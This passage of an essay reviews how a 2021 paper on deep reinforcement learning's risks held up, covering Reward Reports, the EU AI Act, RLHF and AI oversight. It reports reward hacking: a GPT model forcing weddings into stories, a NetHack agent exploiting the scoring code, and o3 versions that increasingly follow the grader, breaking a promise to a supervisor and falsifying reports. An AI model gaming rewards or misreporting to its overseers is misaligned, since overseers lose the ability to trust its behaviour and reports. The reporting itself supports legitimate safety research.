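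The other paper, Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), does cite the DRL paper. Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, had earlier co-written OpenAI's account of the circling boat. He and Whittlestone proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and follow their development. Governments would set the objectives and keep the core data, and could pay outside researchers to do some of the work. They would begin with small pilot projects that met a specific policy need, because a monitoring team is of little use if its findings do not reach decision-makers. The citation comes in a passage on early warning, where Whittlestone and Clark wrote that progress in applying reinforcement learning to the real world could be a prompt to develop new approaches to oversight. Their proposal would have given governments responsibility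 for the tracking that the DRL paper recommended, but Whittlestone had co-written both papers.

Whittlestone and Clark also described something close to a measure of uneven progress. Researchers test image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and on harder variants that show the same things in confusing photographs or as cartoons and sculptures. Suppose the best system's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on the ordinary pictures but only from 20% to 22% on the hard ones. The gap would grow from 60 points to 68, which would suggest that the technology's appeal to users is growing faster than its robustness.

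Robots are harder to measure, because physical tests are expensive and conditions vary between laboratories. Amazon held an annual competition from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark believed Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. They suggested that governments develop better tests for robots.

The proposal would have done less about private training. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get, which would rule out the records of 100 simulated collisions. They did suggest monitoring where developers use large amounts of computing power. A government might then learn that a company was training a large system, but not that the system could not stop on ice.

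### Responsible development: Reward Reports

Other researchers have acted on the DRL paper most clearly in their work on reward functions. The 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues proposed that developers write a "Reward Report" for each reinforcement learning system, and cited the DRL paper on "the need to document RL system capabilities". This reading was slightly generous, because Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby had called for better communication about what developers could guarantee but had not proposed any particular document.

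Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues set out a template for such reports in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They again cited the DRL paper, this time among works on the challenges of reinforcement learning. The template's six parts cover who runs the system, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how its developers tested it, and when they will review it.

In a Reward Report on the heating controller, the landlord would have to state that the reward function gives discomfort a weight of 1 and explain why. The report would name the tenants as people with a stake in the system and explain how they can contest its decisions. It would also list measures that matter but are not part of the reward, such as the number of hours a flat spends below 16 °C, and events that require a new review, such as a flat staying that cold all night. Tests cannot reveal whether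 the landlord chose the weight by mistake, but the report puts the choice in writing. The landlord can still choose 1, or lie about the reason, but the tenants have something specific to challenge.

The report also has a changelog, which records each update to the system, the reason for it, and what its operators have learned since the last one. Gilbert and colleagues considered this the main difference from earlier documentation, such as "model cards", which describe a model at one point in time. The changelog helps with continual learning because an engineer who approved the controller in March can see in June what has changed, if somebody has kept the report up to date.

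With help from the team that built BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, the researchers wrote an example report for it. They wrote others for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The examples show that people can complete the template for quite different systems, but not whether completing it leads anyone to choose a better reward function.

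The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues was more ambitious about enforcement than the DRL paper and much more definite about what responsible DRL development means. They wanted outsiders to be able to audit design choices and challenge them in court. They also compared the future designer of a safety-critical algorithm to a civil engineer, whose credentials public authorities certify.

### Regulation in the European Union

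The recommendation about regulation is the hardest to connect to later action. The European Union's AI Act deals with several of the same problems, but the European Commission published its draft of the law in April 2021, only a month after the DRL paper. The Commission had also already written about human oversight in a 2020 white paper, which Whittlestone and colleagues quoted. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the DRL paper influenced the law.

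The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which covers some of the uses that most worried the three researchers. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, but the Act does not specify how a person should supervise a controller that makes 288,000 decisions a day.

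Its provisions on continual learning are more specific. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later learning. Under Article 43, a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment, unless the change comes from continued learning and the developer specified it in advance as part of the original assessment. This partly addresses the problem of a controller whose policy has changed since its approval, but the developer must be able to say beforehand how far the policy may drift. That is difficult with DRL, because people often choose the method when they cannot specify good behaviour themselves.

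The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as energy and traffic. Much also depends on the technical standards used in the assessments. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that companies might end up marking "their own work" if governments did not help write the standards.

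### From a method to a kind of system

Chan and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 for anticipating harms, but they defined their subject by how a system behaves instead of how its developers trained it. They consider a system more "agentic" the more it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a person in between, acts as if it pursues a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. A program that receives a topic, finds the relevant papers on its own and writes a literature review is considerably more agentic than a search engine, which has these characteristics only to a small degree.

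Both papers raise concerns about autonomy and argue for preparing early. Chan and colleagues included several people at Cambridge, one of them at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Whittlestone worked in 2021. None of this shows that one paper led to the other.

Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning as a leading example, but they pointed out that it is not the only way to build an agent, since large general-purpose models trained by other means could already carry out planning tasks. The change of definition therefore matters for tracking progress, because anyone who looked only for DRL would miss those models.

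## How did the method spread, and which expectations held?

Since 2021, deep reinforcement learning has reached most of its users through language models, a route that Whittlestone and colleagues did not discuss. They focused mainly on robots, infrastructure and recommender systems. They cited GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, only to show that a neural network can have billions of parameters. They also said that personal assistants might follow a breakthrough in generalisation.

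Judging the researchers' expectations requires checking whether each of the six problems appeared and whether it arose in the way they described. How a problem arises matters because people who prepare for the right problem in the wrong place may still miss it. The paper gives no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but one statement is specific enough to check. The researchers did not expect substantial progress soon on safe exploration, value alignment or credit assignment.

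### From predicting text to trial and error

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. It picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of programming this way, but it makes a poor assistant. When asked a question, for example, it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people like. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced it for deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots, so it was three years old when Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby submitted their paper. OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The training had three steps:

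1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and contractors ranked them. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

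In the second step, the reward model learns scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ for two answers that fit this rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead, 95% of the time. Nobody has to write a formula for a good answer. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

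For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, so developers can do without the reward model. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it widely known in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

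$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the words in the right attempts more likely and the words in the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, improved from about 16% to over 70% on a hard American mathematics competition.

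If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which the text training provides. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes the same order of training in the video game Minecraft. A person needs about ten minutes of continuous play to get a diamond, and a program that presses keys at random will almost never get one. OpenAI's researchers first trained their program to imitate videos of human players, then used reinforcement learning.

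Developers now use a similar method to train language models as agents. A coding agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again, and a test at the end can supply the reward. This is the loop of observation, action and reward described in the DRL paper's primer, except that the agent observes and acts through a computer terminal instead of a robot's camera and arm.

### The advances nobody expected soon

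OpenAI published InstructGPT about a year after the DRL paper appeared. This may refute the researchers' statement about value alignment, depending on what counts as substantial progress. RLHF is similar in purpose to the inverse reinforcement learning they had described, but it uses people's judgements instead of demonstrations. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, and applications multiplied as quickly as the researchers had thought such progress would allow. Measured by this growth in applications, the progress came much sooner than they expected.

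Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby were closer to right about safe exploration and credit assignment, but neither obstacle held the method back, because developers found tasks on which these unsolved problems mattered less. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem hurts nobody, so a model can explore freely during training. Credit assignment is still crude in DeepSeek's method, which gives every word of a successful attempt the same credit, including any detours and mistakes. This works because each attempt takes little enough computation that training can average over a great many of them.

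### Rewards: from wedding parties to graders

Rewards learned from people could still be exploited. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from OpenAI, where a team led by Paul Christiano accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The GPT model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that the reward model was poor at assessing sentiment and classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.

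The penalty for drifting is meant to limit this. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing text $y$, $r(y)$ is the text's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then the best policy in the standard version of RLHF satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model ends one story in 1,000 with a wedding, and that weddings score 3 while all other endings score 1. The best policy ends about 5% of stories with a wedding when $\beta = 0.5$, and 96% when $\beta = 0.2$. The penalty limits how much the policy exploits a bad score but doesn't correct the score.

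More capable systems also find more loopholes, as Whittlestone and colleagues' argument implied. In another of the anecdotes, researchers used a language model's assessment of progress to reward a program for exploring the dungeon game NetHack. The program's task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it was credited with success 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the game's scoring code counted the task as done. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick.

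In both cases the score was wrong. A model can also learn something undesirable from a correct score, because it may come to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it is pursuing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

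They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. If $R$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

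$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants double}) - R(\text{grader wants single})$$

where the leadership always wants the opposite of the grader. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (The researchers converted the shares to log-odds before subtracting, so that shares close to 0% or 100% could still register a change.) They repeated this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. That took 36 trained copies of each version, which they compared on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

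Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

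The evidence is limited because the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding evaluations, all four versions came from one run, and none had the safety training that a released model gets. The researchers checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the rise. They also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on one style feature rose from 33 percentage points to 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

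As expected in the DRL paper, the pursuit of reward led to the reward problem, but it appeared in a form that is harder to notice than a boat going in circles. A model that is honest because it has learned that graders reward honesty will pass an honesty test but may behave differently when nobody is grading.

### Oversight of code, and training out of sight

The researchers expected pressure to remove slow human approval from fast automated processes, such as a building's energy control. By 2026 this pressure was clear in software development. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that humans remained involved, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration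 of AI research and development.

Code is easier to oversee than 200 valves because a change to a program can wait until someone has read it. But the 88% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts the changes for which the AI needed help, not the changes that somebody checked. As models improve, the figure could fall even if nobody decides that less oversight is safe. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, called human review the next bottleneck, and companies usually try to remove bottlenecks.

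Weeks after Google's report, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may both be true, because AI can contribute a good deal to a new model without speeding up the whole research process. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect the use of AI in research to leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see that use as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

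Whittlestone and colleagues feared private training, which has become normal for language models. This required no breakthrough in simulating the physical world, because the models can practise inside a company's data centre. Ginzburg (2026), in Ynet's *Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it to the public*, reports that when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it at first limited access to security experts and selected partners. The evidence that o3 increasingly followed its grader came from unfinished versions that the public never used. Outsiders learned of it because OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, published their joint results.

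An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the United States government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government's actions amounted to licensing in practice, since it had also used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. Examining a finished model for a month could reveal dangerous abilities, but not how its behaviour had changed during training, which Højmark and colleagues needed earlier versions to study. Access tied to release also does little about models that a company only uses internally.

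### Robots, infrastructure and learning after release

Sim-to-real transfer did improve. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a racing drone largely in simulation, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a controller in simulation and then used it to shape the plasma in a fusion reactor. Neither system had to learn by crashing a drone or damaging a reactor, so simulation eased the problem of safe exploration much as the DRL paper had said it could. The drone still succeeded only in conditions like those it had trained for. A change in lighting could make its vision system fail, and human pilots coped better with such changes.

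The three researchers worried most about exploration in infrastructure, where the spread of DRL has been less visible. When Dharna and colleagues listed real-world successes of reinforcement learning in August 2026, they chose data-centre cooling, fusion control and chip design, all from papers published in 2021 and 2022. The list is not exhaustive, and an electricity company may have little reason to publish what it uses. But Google was already cooling its data centres with DRL when the three researchers' paper came out, and none of the examples involves putting a city's traffic or power supply under the control of a system that learns while in operation.

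The assumption that most high-impact uses would need continual learning has not held up well. Language models reached mass use even though developers normally freeze their networks before release. Users can still adapt a model to a new task by putting instructions, examples and documents in the prompt, which they can't do with a factory arm run by a frozen network.

Their worry about approvals going out of date still applies when models are replaced instead of changing gradually. Google released four Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026. An inspector who approved the October model would know exactly what they had approved, unlike the engineer whose heating controller drifts between March and June. But the approval could be just as useless for the system people were using by December.

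### Data, misuse and work

The demand for data grew as expected, though the first source was text that people had already put on the internet rather than sensors in city streets. RLHF then added a demand for people's judgements. Verifiable rewards reduce the need for personal data, since a program can check a proof without any. But companies still want to know how people use their products. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, and for those who agreed, it extended how long it stores that data from 30 days to five years. The incentive to collect data is therefore much as the DRL paper described, but users supply a lot of it themselves, in conversations that can reveal more than a motion sensor would.

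Current concerns about misuse look even more like the paper's. Its two examples were disinformation and cyberattacks, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed harmful manipulation and cybersecurity among four areas in which severe risks were most likely, along with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. But small groups did not have to wait for DRL to need less data and computing power, because they can use a model that was extremely expensive to train if its developer offers it to the public. The paper did not consider that the developer could then control misuse by refusing requests or restricting access, as Google did with Argon. Argon can also find and repair security flaws, so whether attackers or defenders gain more remains as open a question as it was in 2021.

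The paper expected change in manual jobs, but the early signs of it are in office jobs. Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), reported a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

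That study named AI only as a possible cause. The timing is also a reason for caution, because the decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Even if AI explains only some of the later decline, the DRL paper directed attention to the wrong workers. It expected better robot hands to put jobs at risk, but language models learned to write code and documents first.

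### Good reasoning, or problems too general to miss?

The paper's successes may have come from reasoning about how DRL learns, or from describing problems so general that almost any powerful technology would have produced them. One can test this by replacing "DRL" with "powerful AI" in each expectation and checking whether any meaning is lost.

The paper's expectations about misuse, data collection and jobs depend very little on deep reinforcement learning (DRL). A model that had only learned to predict text could still write propaganda, and its developer would still want more data. Any fast machine creates pressure to remove slow human approval. These expectations were sensible, but their coming true is not much evidence that studying DRL in particular helped.

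The expectation about rewards, which was not new in 2021, depends much more on the method. A model trained without a reward does not learn to exploit loopholes in one. The o3 results connect this behaviour to training more directly than an anecdote can, because they compare versions from the same run and show that sensitivity to the grader grew while sensitivity to other authorities barely changed. Later versions were also more capable, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of ability.

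The paper's four conditions for where DRL works best were also better than its examples. Mathematics and programming meet those conditions far better than hospitals or city streets do. The steps are discrete, a program can check many of the results, and a computer can make millions of attempts. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, three months before the paper's submission, and could already write simple programs. A reader who applied the four conditions to what computers could then do, rather than to the industries DRL researchers usually discussed, might have thought of code.
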